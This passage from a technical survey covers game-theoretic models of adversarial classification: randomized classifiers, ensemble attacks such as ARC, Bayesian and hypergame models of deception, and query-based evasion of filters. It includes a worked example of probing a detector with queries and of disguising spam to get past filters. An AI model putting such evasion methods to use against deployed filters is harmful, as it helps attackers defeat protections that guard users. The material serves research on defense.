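| Even mixture of "left" and "right" | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| "Both ends": +1 below −1/2 and above 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### When a fixed classifier is enough

Pydi and Jog let the defender assign any measurable region of the feature space to one class and the rest to the other, and proved that the game then has a pure equilibrium. The attacker moves each object by at most ε to make the two classes overlap as much as possible. The value of the game is the best classifier's error rate on the moved objects. This value can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart, since otherwise the attacker can make objects from both classes meet in the middle. In the three-point example the classes are 1 apart, so "both ends" would make no errors if the budget were below 1/2.

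Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed how to turn any randomized two-class classifier into a fixed one that is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers +1. The defender could produce the same probabilities by drawing a threshold α between 0 and 1 and answering +1 whenever h(x) exceeds α. To cause an error on a +1 object, the attacker moves it to where h is lowest. That move fools every threshold rule that any allowed move could fool, so keeping α secret doesn't help the defender. If h is continuous or takes only finitely many values, then

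R(h) = ∫₀¹ R(h_α) dα

where R is the adversarial risk and h_α is the rule with threshold α. Since R(h) is an average, at least one fixed threshold must do as well or better.

In the three-point example, the even mixture has h = 1/2 at both ends and h = 0 in the middle. Thresholds below 1/2 give the "both ends" rule, with a risk of 1. The other thresholds give the rule that always outputs −1, with a risk of 1/2. The average of these risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the mixture.

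For a mixture of classifiers, the threshold rule is a weighted vote among them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another general way to turn classifiers that add random noise to their inputs into deterministic ones that perform as well.

However, the defender must be able to use the fixed rule. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in the plane where the best straight-line boundary has a risk of 1/3 and an even mixture of two lines has a risk of 1/4. A rule that combines the two lines does at least as well as the mixture, but its boundary has a corner, so a defender limited to straight lines has to randomize. They prove that mixtures of classifiers cannot help if the allowed set is closed under union and intersection, meaning that for any two rules in the set, the set also contains the rule that outputs +1 where either does and the rule that outputs +1 where both do.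 The defender in the two-sensor game cannot combine the detectors because only one can run at a time.

Mixing lines helps in that example because the payoff is a count of errors. With a convex loss, the defender can average the weights of two linear classifiers, and the resulting classifier's loss is at most the average of their losses. Meunier and colleagues proved that if both the loss and the set of classifiers are convex, the duality gap is zero even when the defender cannot randomize.

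The linear game of Balcan and colleagues uses a convex loss and has a pure equilibrium. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker's budget is large enough to erase the difference between its averages for the two classes. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to erase that difference and shifts the other features by the full budget. The defender gives every non-robust feature zero weight. All equilibria have the same classifier.

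### When changes cost the attacker something

In both of these pure equilibria, the attacker's changes don't affect the classifier's answers. Balcan's attacker alters features that the classifier ignores. In the three-point example, the attacker moves +1 objects to 0 although the defender always answers −1. These changes matter only because they stop the defender from switching to a different classifier.

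Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, equal to λ times either the share of objects altered or the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1. The attacker then alters only objects close enough to the boundary to be misclassified. After the defender adjusts the classifier to those changes, a different attack is best, so no pure equilibrium exists.

The three-point example behaves the same way if altering an object reduces the attacker's payoff by the equivalent of 0.1 errors. The attacker now alters nothing when the defender always answers −1. The defender then does better with "both ends", which makes no errors on unaltered objects. The attacker responds by altering every object, and the defender has to change the rule again.

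The defender can do better by using "both ends" with a probability just under 0.1 and otherwise answering −1. An attack now raises the chance of an error on any object by less than 0.1, which is too little to justify the attack. The defender is wrong about just over 45% of objects, compared with 50% for the best fixed classifier. The mixture works by deterring attacks, and its advantage disappears as λ approaches zero. Pinot and colleagues' general construction has the same limitation. They combine a classifier with the best response to the attack on it, and their proof requires the second classifier's weight to be below λ.

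Their theorem is therefore consistent with Pydi and Jog's, which assumes no penalty for changes within the attacker's budget. Which theorem applies depends on the attacker. Painting takes money and time even if it fails to fool a drone, while a program that alters digital images needs almost no extra money or time to change one more pixel.

### More than two classes

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the threshold argument works only for two classes. With three, a fixed classifier may do worse than a randomized one even if the defender can use any rule. Suppose three equally common classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move an object a distance of at most 1. The attacker can move an object from its corner to the midpoint of either adjacent side, so each midpoint can be reached from two classes, but no point can be reached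 from all three.

A fixed classifier must favor one class at each midpoint, and only one class can be favored at both of its midpoints. The attacker can therefore fool the classifier about the other two classes, for a risk of 2/3. Tossing a fair coin at each midpoint to choose between the two classes that can reach it reduces the risk to 1/2. With two classes, the attacker can only lower the probability of the correct answer, but here the attacker must also choose which wrong class to imitate, and the better choice depends on a coin toss the attacker cannot see.

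In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study discrete data with several classes. They concluded that randomization can be crucial to robustness in this setting. Most image benchmarks have at least ten classes, so the two-class theorems do not rule out a gain from randomizing on them.

### How much a mixture can gain

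Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also calculated in 2023 exactly how much a mixture gains over its members. For each object, take the share of classifiers in the mixture that the attacker could fool with a change tailored to each. Then subtract the largest share that any single change can fool. They call the result the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The risk of the mixture is

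R(mixture) = average R of its members − average gap

In the three-point example, each member has a risk of 1. The gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for objects at 0 and zero for the others, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 3/4.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the case of two classifiers with adversarial risks η₁ and η₂. Let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change. Mixing beats the better classifier only if

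q > |η₁ − η₂|

An even mixture is then always best, with a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2, which is at least half the larger of the two classifiers' risks. For mixing to help much, the classifiers must therefore be about equally robust but vulnerable to different changes. The second condition is hard to meet because a change that fools one neural network often fools another.

### Randomized ensembles under better attacks

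Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two neural networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first by adversarial training and the second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first, and used the second for 20% of inputs. Under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, with a budget of 8/255, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, it classified 80% correctly, compared with 83%. Meunier and colleagues trained all the networks in their mixtures together and found a gain of only a little over one percentage point. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

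The large gain came from a weakness in the test. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the adapted PGD follows the gradient of the average loss and so attacks a kind of average classifier that may not be in the mixture. Suppose moving an input one unit east fools the first network and moving it one unit north fools the second. If the budget is one unit in any direction, following the average gradient moves the input northeast, to a point about 0.7 units east and 0.7 north, which fools neither network. Moving it one unit east or one unit north would have worked half the time, because it would have fooled one of the two networks.

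Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each network it looks for a change that would fool it, and keeps the change if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They trained new mixtures by Pinot's method and measured the percentage of altered images classified correctly. The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other collections:

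| Image collection | Single network, adversarial training | Mixture, adapted PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

Against ARC, every mixture did worse than its first network alone, so the defender's best policy was not to randomize. Adapted PGD did not reveal this weakness even with more random starting points. On CIFAR-10, ten restarts slightly raised the mixture's measured accuracy, to 63.0%, because the changes with the highest average loss were not the ones that caused the most errors. For a mixture of three networks trained by another method, DVERGE, accuracy was 43.4% under adapted PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

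Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 condition explains why Pinot's mixture fails. The attacker can always fool the second network, so η₂ = 1. On CIFAR-10 the first network has η₁ of about 0.54, so q would have to exceed 0.46 for the mixture to help. That would require the attacker to be unable to fool both networks at once on most of the 54% of images where it can fool the first. These results do not contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because the attacker in the experiments faced no penalty for changes within the budget.

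Randomizing can still save computation. A weighted vote runs every network on every input, while a random draw runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a training method, BARRE, that produces mixtures about as robust as a leading voting ensemble while using a fraction of the computation per input.

All these results concern the average error rate. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that randomizing works less well against an attacker who can make several independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt works half the time, three attempts give the attacker a success rate of 87.5%. This matters for spam, because a spammer can resend a message. It matters less for a truck that a drone destroys the first time it is detected.

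### Finding the equilibrium

A proof that an equilibrium exists does not provide a practical way to find it. Meunier and colleagues' algorithm for mixing a given set of classifiers needs the best attack on the current mixture at each step, and computing that attack is usually NP-hard. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* that Meunier and colleagues' other method, which trains the networks as well as mixing them, is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Xie and colleagues proved that their own method converges, but only for an idealized version that updates continuously instead of in steps.

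*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that for a wide class of the smooth losses used in training, the two-class game still has a best classifier, a best attack and no duality gap. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses one of these losses to prove the same for the number of errors. But Frank and Niles-Weed cite a proof that, with losses in common use, a classifier that minimizes the smooth loss under attack can fail to minimize the number of errors.

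They also showed that one attack can be the strongest possible against every classifier that minimizes the smooth loss, which might explain why attacks often transfer between networks. They suggest improving the attack and the classifier together, whereas adversarial training computes a new attack on each version of the network. The transfer result depends on the attacker facing no penalty for making changes. With Pinot's penalty, an attack designed without seeing the classifier always does worse than one tailored to it.

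An equilibrium also need not be good for the defender. In the three-point example with all classifiers allowed, the defender can do no better than guess. Balcan and colleagues tested their game on artificial data with one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust features. A classifier trained by alternating attacks and updates used the weak features and had 100% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack. A classifier trained directly on the worst-case loss relied mainly on the robust feature, as the equilibrium requires, and had 70% accuracy in both cases.

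## What each side knows about the other

In most of the models so far, both players know the whole game. In practice, an attacker can often learn about a classifier by testing it, but a defender has to guess the attacker's payoffs or infer them from the attacker's behavior. A player may also be unaware that the other has a certain move, a problem that hypergame models address.

### Learning a classifier by testing it

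*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who knows which features a classifier uses but not their weights. The attacker can submit any input and see whether the classifier flags it. One input is ideal for the attacker, such as the email that sells best, and every departure from it is less useful. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and looks for the most useful input that passes. Finding that input can take much less information than copying the whole classifier.

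If the classifier is linear and the features can take any value, the attacker can use a line search, which changes one feature at a time until the classifier's decision changes. Suppose a server flags a user when x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 20, where x₁ is the user's average page requests per minute and x₂ is their average failed logins per hour. The attacker would like to use (12, 6), which the server flags, and knows that (4, 1) passes.

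1. The attacker turns the flagged input into the harmless one, a feature at a time. The server still flags (4, 6) but passes (4, 1), so x₂ matters.
2. The attacker tries a value of x₂ halfway between 1 and 6 and keeps halving the interval that contains the boundary. This leads to x₂ = 4.
3. The attacker lowers x₂ by 1, to 3, and raises x₁ until the alarm returns, just above x₁ = 8. A rise of 4 in x₁ makes up for a fall of 1 in x₂, so x₂ has four times the weight.
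4. The attacker goes back to (12, 6) and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. If both features cost the same to change, this means lowering x₂ to 2.

With more features, the attacker repeats step 3 for each one. Ten queries narrow an interval about a thousandfold, so a precise estimate takes few queries. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

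Halving does not work for words, because a message either contains a word or does not. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the classifier's answer is NP-complete, but the attacker can do well without knowing this. The attacker starts from a legitimate message and treats it as a list of changes to the ideal spam. The attacker then keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes, until neither is possible. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would have more effect than two of the current ones combined, and the attacker could make another replacement.

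Lowd and Meek tested this method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. The attacker knew only a list of English words that the filter might use. The table gives medians over 1,000 runs, except in the last column:

| Filter and word list | Words changed | Cost relative to cheapest disguise | Queries | Most queries in any run |
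|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the classifier's answer, 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get past this by starting from another pair of messages.

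Secrecy therefore gives little protection against a spammer who can send thousands of messages to a test account. It protects more when each query risks something valuable, but how much more depends on the number of queries the attacker needs. Suppose the defender in the two-sensor game secretly uses the thermal detector every time, against 1,000 vehicles. An attacker who hedges by mixing the two disguises loses about 582. If the attacker instead sends ten painted vehicles first, the thermal detector finds about eight of them, while the visual detector would have found about two. This difference is enough to identify the thermal detector about 97% of the time. The attacker can then put heat screens on the other 990 vehicles and lose about 404 in total. An attacker who needed 10,000 tests, as in the spam experiment, would run out of vehicles.

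Randomizing also makes testing less useful to the attacker, who can then learn only the equilibrium probabilities, which the defender could safely announce. Lowd and Meek left open how much an attacker can learn by watching without sending queries, and whether that knowledge stays useful after the defender retrains.

### Attackers of unknown type

A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs can give each possible set of payoffs a probability. In a Bayesian game, each possible set is called a type. The attacker knows their own type, while the defender knows only the probabilities. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of attacker plays a best response to the defender's strategy, and the defender plays the strategy that does best on average across the types. Großhans and colleagues used this approach for predicting numbers, and *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression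 Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same class of games.

For classification, Roussillon and Loiseau reduced the defender's problem to one number per type. Let an attacker of type i gain Uᵢ(v) from an undetected attack with pattern v and lose Lᵢ(v) from a detected one. If the defender flags v with probability π(v), the attacker expects Uᵢ(v) − π(v)[Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)]. To keep this at or below some limit Gᵢ for every type and pattern, the defender needs

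π(v) = max { 0, maxᵢ [Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)] }

Flagging more often than this would only add false alarms. The defender chooses the limits Gᵢ that best balance attackers' gains against false alarms.

Consider again the threshold game with three patterns, which are worth 1, 2 and 3 to an attacker. Half of the people are attackers, and a false alarm costs the defender 10. Suppose now that detection costs 60% of attackers 4 and the other 40% 8, because it also exposes their other accounts. The attacker keeps the reward in either case, so the formula becomes (reward − G)/4 for the first type and (reward − G)/8 for the second. The best limits are 1.5 for the first type and 1 for the second:

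| Pattern | Share of normal traffic | Alarm probability if all attackers lose 4 | Alarm probability if all lose 8 | Alarm probability with both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.125 | max(0.5/4, 1/8) = 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | max(1.5/4, 2/8) = 0.375 |

With both types present, the defender flags pattern 3 more often than against either type alone. Attackers who lose 8 make it worthwhile to flag pattern 2. Flagging pattern 2 makes it a worse alternative to pattern 3 for attackers who lose 4, so the defender can gain by flagging pattern 3 more often.

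The defender's payoff per attacker is −(0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1) − 10 × (0.3 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.375) = −2.425. Against the same mixture, the rule for attackers who lose 4 would give −2.5, and the rule for those who lose 8 would give −2.475. If the defender could recognize each attacker's type, the average would be −2.25. In this example, not knowing the type lowers the payoff by 0.175, which is more than the further loss of 0.075 or 0.05 from using the wrong rule.

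As in the game with one type, the defender can produce the best alarm probabilities by choosing a threshold at random. Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated this with the amounts of 284,807 real card payments and a simulated fraudster who gains the full amount if undetected and nothing otherwise. The bank flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time when blocking an honest payment cost it 0.6% of the payment's value, and about 10% of the time when blocking cost 7.4%. By the formula, the fraudster's expected gain is at most about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second.

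The defender can learn these limits from labeled examples without knowing how common each type is, but must still know each type's payoffs. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) also drops the usual assumption that the players know the distribution of types.

### Forecasting the attacker

A Bayesian game normally assumes common knowledge, so the attacker has to know what probabilities the defender gives to each type. Adversarial risk analysis does without this assumption. The defender treats the attacker's choice as a random event, forecasts it and then picks the best reply to the forecast. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues applied this to the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues. If q(x → x′) is the probability that a spammer who starts with message x sends x′, then

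P(x′ | spam) = Σₓ q(x → x′) P(x | spam)

In the 2004 model every q is 0 or 1. This certainty was a weakness in the three-word example, where the new filter passed messages containing only "mortgage" on the assumption that any spammer would have added the other two words. If no spammers disguised their messages, the odds that such a message was spam would be 135 to 1. If a share s of spammers leave it unchanged, the odds are 135s to 1, which is above the threshold of 5.5 when s is more than about 4%. A defender who is less than about 96% sure that spammers will add the words should therefore keep flagging the plain message.

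To estimate q, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues simulated 1,000 spammers with random gains, costs, attitudes to risk and beliefs about the filter, and counted how many chose each disguise. The beliefs are the hardest to model, because what a spammer expects from the filter depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. The researchers suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a deliberately vague distribution there.

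In their tests where a spammer could add one word to each message, the new filter classified 91.9% of messages correctly, compared with 76.1% for naive Bayes. When the spammer could add two words to messages from the Ling-Spam collection, naive Bayes missed all the spam and a faster version of the new filter missed 5.7%. These tests favored the method because the spammer's true gains and costs were the averages of the distributions that the defender had assumed. But accuracy stayed above 87% when the researchers shifted the spammer's beliefs away from the forecast. Allowing for more uncertainty in the forecast made the filter less accurate against a spammer who behaved as expected.

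### Attackers who feign their payoffs

A defender who meets the same attacker repeatedly can try different strategies and learn the attacker's payoffs from the responses. The attacker can exploit this by responding as if the payoffs were different. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give an example, in which the leader (here the defender) has the first payoff in each cell:

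| | Attacker plays b₁ | Attacker plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender plays a₁** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Defender plays a₂** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest attacker always plays b₁, so the defender learns to play a₁, and the attacker gets 0.1. If the attacker instead answers a₁ with b₂, giving up 0.05 each time, the defender finds that a₁ yields 0.1 and a₂ yields 0.2. The defender then settles on a₂, and the attacker gets 1.

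Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, determined how far such deception can go when the leader may randomize. They proved that a follower can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least the maximin value, the most that the leader can guarantee whatever the follower does. The follower cannot push the leader below this value because the leader could switch to the strategy that guarantees it. To bring about an outcome above this value, the follower can respond to every other commitment in the way that harms the leader most. The difficult part of the proof was to show that some consistent set of false payoffs always explains the follower's behavior, and that the follower can compute these payoffs in polynomial time.

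In the example, the defender can guarantee 0.233 by playing a₁ a third of the time. The attacker's best deception is to act as if b₂ were the better response whenever the defender plays a₁ more than a third of the time. The defender then commits to one-third and gets 0.233 instead of 0.3, while the attacker gets 0.7 instead of 0.1.

Feigning cannot help the attacker in a zero-sum game such as the two-sensor game, where the defender gets only the maximin value anyway. When the players' aims are only partly opposed, feigning can deprive the defender of the extra payoff it hopes to gain from knowing this. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier findings that the attacker's best deception in security games is usually to behave as if the game were zero-sum.

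The attacker must know a lot to do this. Birmpas and colleagues assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs, and Yu and Chen conclude that a follower who sees only their own rewards does best to respond honestly. But Chen, Deng and colleagues proved that a follower can learn the best deception by reporting different false payoffs and observing the leader's commitments, in a number of trials that grows only polynomially. This works only if the leader treats each trial as a new opponent, which is plausible on a website where anyone can open many accounts. The follower may also be unable to control which commitment the leader chooses when several are equally good for the leader, and in one of Birmpas and colleagues' examples this reduces the follower's best payoff from 1 to 0. Without such ties, the follower can get as close to the best payoff as desired.

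The defender can respond by announcing in advance a strategy for every set of payoffs the attacker might feign, but even approximating the best such plan is NP-hard. Patience may be more practical. The attacker in the example accepts a lower payoff now for a higher one later, and Chen, Deng and colleagues cite work showing that a leader who is more patient than the follower can induce honest responses.

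A defender can also deceive an attacker who learns by trial and error. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the leader (here, the defender) first rewards one of the follower's actions until its average payoff looks high, then switches to a strategy against which that action does poorly. The paper proves that the leader benefits in games that meet certain conditions, but not in all games. A spam filter could do the same by letting one disguise through until spammers relied on it and then blocking it, but users would receive more spam in the meantime.

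## Hypergames: models of military deception against machine perception

A hypergame is a model in which each player acts on a private view of the game. A player may be wrong about who else is playing, what moves they have or which outcomes they prefer. Bennett introduced the term in 1977, and *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) reviews the work that followed. In a Bayesian game, by contrast, a defender may not know which type of attacker is present but has a complete list of the possible types. Hypergames suit military deception because it often works by keeping something off the enemy's list, such as a secret sensor or a new camouflage paint.

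In the notation of Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, a hypergame consists of the set of players and one complete game for each player i:

Gⁱ = (Iⁱ, Aⁱ, uⁱ)

Here Iⁱ is the set of players i thinks are taking part, Aⁱ is the set of moves i thinks they have, and uⁱ gives the payoffs i thinks they receive. In an ordinary game, Gⁱ is the same for everyone. In the simplest hypergames, each player i assumes that Gⁱ is the true game and that the others see it too, so only an outside analyst knows that the views differ.

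The first hypergame studies explained past conflicts, often ones that ended in a strategic surprise. A strategic surprise is an outcome missing from one side's view of the game. A well-known example is the fall of France in 1940, which Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, compare to rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors is an option.

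### Levels of awareness

Suppose that the defender in the two-sensor game owns both detectors, but the attacker believes there is only a thermal one. The attacker therefore plans to put a heat screen on every vehicle and expects a detection rate of 0.4. The actual rate depends on what each side knows about the other's view:

| Level | What the players know | Defender's choice | Attacker's choice | Detection |
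|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both know about both detectors | Visual with probability 4/11 | Paint with probability 5/11 | 0.582 |
| 1 | The attacker does not know about the visual detector, and the defender does not realize this | Visual with probability 4/11 | Heat screen | 0.582 |
| 2 | The defender realizes it | Visual | Heat screen | 0.9 |
| 3 | The attacker has found out about the visual detector and knows that the defender still thinks it is secret | Visual | Paint | 0.2 |

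An analyst solves a first-level hypergame by finding the equilibrium of each player's own game, taking that player's move from it, and combining the moves. Sasaki and Kijima call the result a hyper Nash equilibrium. The payoffs come from the true game, so they may surprise one or both players. At the second level, the analyst finds the attacker's move in the attacker's game as the defender understands it, then finds the defender's best response. The third level adds another such step. The levels could continue indefinitely, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three because experiments suggest that people seldom reason further.

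A defender usually cannot be sure which level applies. Vane proposed a formula for this situation, called hypergame expected utility:

HEU = (1 − g) × (expected payoff if the player's beliefs are right) + g × (worst-case payoff)

The probability that the opponent has outguessed the player is g. For a defender who always uses the visual detector, HEU is 0.9(1 − g) + 0.2g. As long as g is below 5/11, or about 45%, this is higher than the 0.582 that the equilibrium mix guarantees.

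### A hidden radar and a hidden paint

Now suppose that both sides know about the two detectors, but the defender also has a secret radar that detects vehicles with probability 0.7 under either disguise. The attacker mixes paint and heat screens as before, expecting a detection probability of 0.582. But the defender uses the radar, so out of 100 vehicles the attacker loses about 70 instead of 58. Chance alone would produce losses this heavy only about 1% of the time, so the attacker will soon suspect that something is wrong and may eventually trace the extra losses to the radar's signals.

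Discovering the radar does not help an attacker who has only the two disguises, because neither works against it. Detection stays at 0.7, so the defender gains nothing from keeping the radar secret. Secrecy matters only if the attacker can develop a countermeasure. For example, a net might reduce radar detection to 0.1 but leave a vehicle easy to find by eye (0.9) or by heat (0.8). With three detectors and three disguises, the value of the game is 29/47, or about 0.617. Keeping the radar secret then raises the probability of detection by about 0.083 per flight for as long as it delays the net.

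The attacker can also have a secret. Suppose a new paint cuts thermal detection of painted vehicles from 0.8 to 0.3, while visual detection stays at 0.2. The defender does not know this and continues to use the visual detector with probability 4/11, expecting 0.582. The attacker paints every vehicle, and detection falls to

(4/11 × 0.2) + (7/11 × 0.3) ≈ 0.264

A defender who knew about the paint would always use the thermal detector, but would still get only 0.3. Surprise therefore accounts for only 0.036 of the total loss of 0.318. The remaining loss, about 0.282, comes from the paint's effectiveness, and the defender would need a better detector to recover any of it.

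The third row of this table repeats the earlier case of the secret visual detector:

| Secret | Who is unaware | Detection that player expects | Actual detection | Detection once both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Attacker | 0.582 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New paint | Defender | 0.582 | 0.264 | 0.3 |
| Visual detector | Attacker | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.582 |

Surprise is worth far more in the third case because the mistaken attacker puts a heat screen on every vehicle, and the visual detector is good at finding heat screens. Kovach and colleagues call a hyper Nash equilibrium stable if it is also a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Only the radar case is stable. In the other two, the deceived player would change strategy on learning the truth.

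These calculations require mixed strategies and numerical payoffs, whereas the early studies only ranked outcomes from best to worst. Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima extended the theory to cover both in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*.

### Bayesian games and signaling games

Sasaki and Kijima proved that an analyst can turn any simple hypergame into a Bayesian game that predicts the same moves. If a move is missing from a player's view, the analyst adds it with a payoff of minus infinity for whoever uses it. Each view then becomes a type, and a player of that type is certain that the other players share the view. In the radar example, the attacker would know that radar exists but be sure that the defender would never use it.

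Once the defender uses radar, an attacker who had dismissed it as useless to the defender might react differently from one who had never thought of it and now has to reconsider the whole game. Sasaki and Kijima add that the hypergame does not specify which kind of attacker is involved. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypergame to study secret sensors because a Bayesian attacker would need a list of the sensors that the defender might be hiding.

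In a signaling game, one player has private information and sends a signal that may be false, and the other decides how much to believe it. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) applies signaling games to computer networks, with the defender as sender and the attacker as receiver. Kovach and colleagues describe a model by Carroll and Grosu in which a defender can disguise decoy computers as normal ones, or normal ones as decoys. In equilibrium, the defender may make all the computers look alike. The attacker then learns nothing from a computer's appearance but still knows how common decoys are.

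*Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) also assumes a wary opponent. Its attacker moves toward a false goal to draw defenses away from the real one, and the defender plans for that possibility. In both models, the deceived player knows what tricks are possible and allows for them, whereas the victim in a hypergame may not, so its beliefs can be wrong on average as well as in a particular case.

### Planning a deception

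Jie Fu and colleagues, some of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, have developed algorithms that plan deceptions over many moves. They represent a conflict as a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are moves. In Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues (2020), *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives*, the defender places decoys that the attacker does not know about. Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs*, distinguish two kinds. A trap looks like an ordinary point on the attacker's route, while a fake target looks like something worth attacking. (Both are ruses, which the law of armed conflict permits, unlike perfidy.)

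The 2024 method begins by finding every situation from which the attacker can be sure of reaching a real target:

1. Start with the targets themselves.
2. Add each situation in which it is the attacker's turn and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add each situation in which it is the defender's turn and every move leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.

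Outside this set, the defender can protect the targets without deception, but inside it needs to lead the attacker to a decoy. The plan must also be stealthy, meaning the attacker sees nothing suspicious before reaching the decoy.

If the attacker always takes the shortest route to what looks like a target, fake targets can protect the defender in more situations than traps can. A fake depot that is closer than the real one attracts the attacker, while a trap catches only an attacker who happens to come that way. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that when the players randomize, neither protects the defender in more situations than the other, and deception as a whole helps the defender less. An attacker who sometimes takes a longer route may reach the real depot by luck.

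There are more than two million ways to place 5 decoys in 50 locations. A simpler method than checking every placement is to add one decoy at a time, always choosing the location that protects the most additional situations. This requires checking only 240 options. If each new decoy adds no more protection than it would have added earlier, this method protects at least 63% as many situations as the best placement.

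Udupa and colleagues worked out when to reveal a secret sensor. Their defender is a system, such as a robot, that must reach a goal while an attacker jams its sensors. The attacker learns of the secret sensor when the defender first uses it, but needs time to respond, for instance to move a jammer into range. Their algorithm first finds the situations from which the defender is certain to succeed after revealing the sensor, given the attacker's delay. It then looks for a way to reach one of them using only the sensors the attacker already knows about. They proved that the defender gains nothing by acting unexpectedly before using the secret sensor. They tested the method in two simulated scenarios, assuming that the defender knows how long the attacker will take to respond.

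A defender can also lie about sensors the attacker already knows about. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) models a deceiver who changes the payoff table the victim sees, within a fixed budget. In the two-sensor game, the defender might leak a false report that the visual detector finds only 70% of vehicles with heat screens, when the true rate is 90%. The attacker would then calculate that the best mix uses screens two-thirds of the time, up from 6/11. The defender would raise detection from 0.582 to 0.667 by always using the visual detector. This gain depends on how the attacker chooses, since one who ignored the report and kept the old mix would hold detection at 0.582.

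### Tests on real perception systems

Hypergame models have had little testing on real machine perception. As of April 2026, Trencsenyi and colleagues had found 49 studies in which hypergames guided decisions, or could, rather than only explaining past events. They classed 22 as theoretical, 12 as tests in a controlled setting, and 15 as tests in realistic simulations or scenarios based on real life. Cybersecurity was the most common subject. None of the applications they describe measures whether a disguise fools a trained image or sensor classifier.

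Recent work has moved closer to physical sensing. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies how to alter a robot's sensors, within a budget, so that the robot goes to a decoy. It builds on hypergame research but does not use a hypergame itself. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines hypergames with reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. It notes that earlier hypergame research on cyber deception mostly concerned fixed or slow-moving networks, where energy and wireless bandwidth were not major limits.

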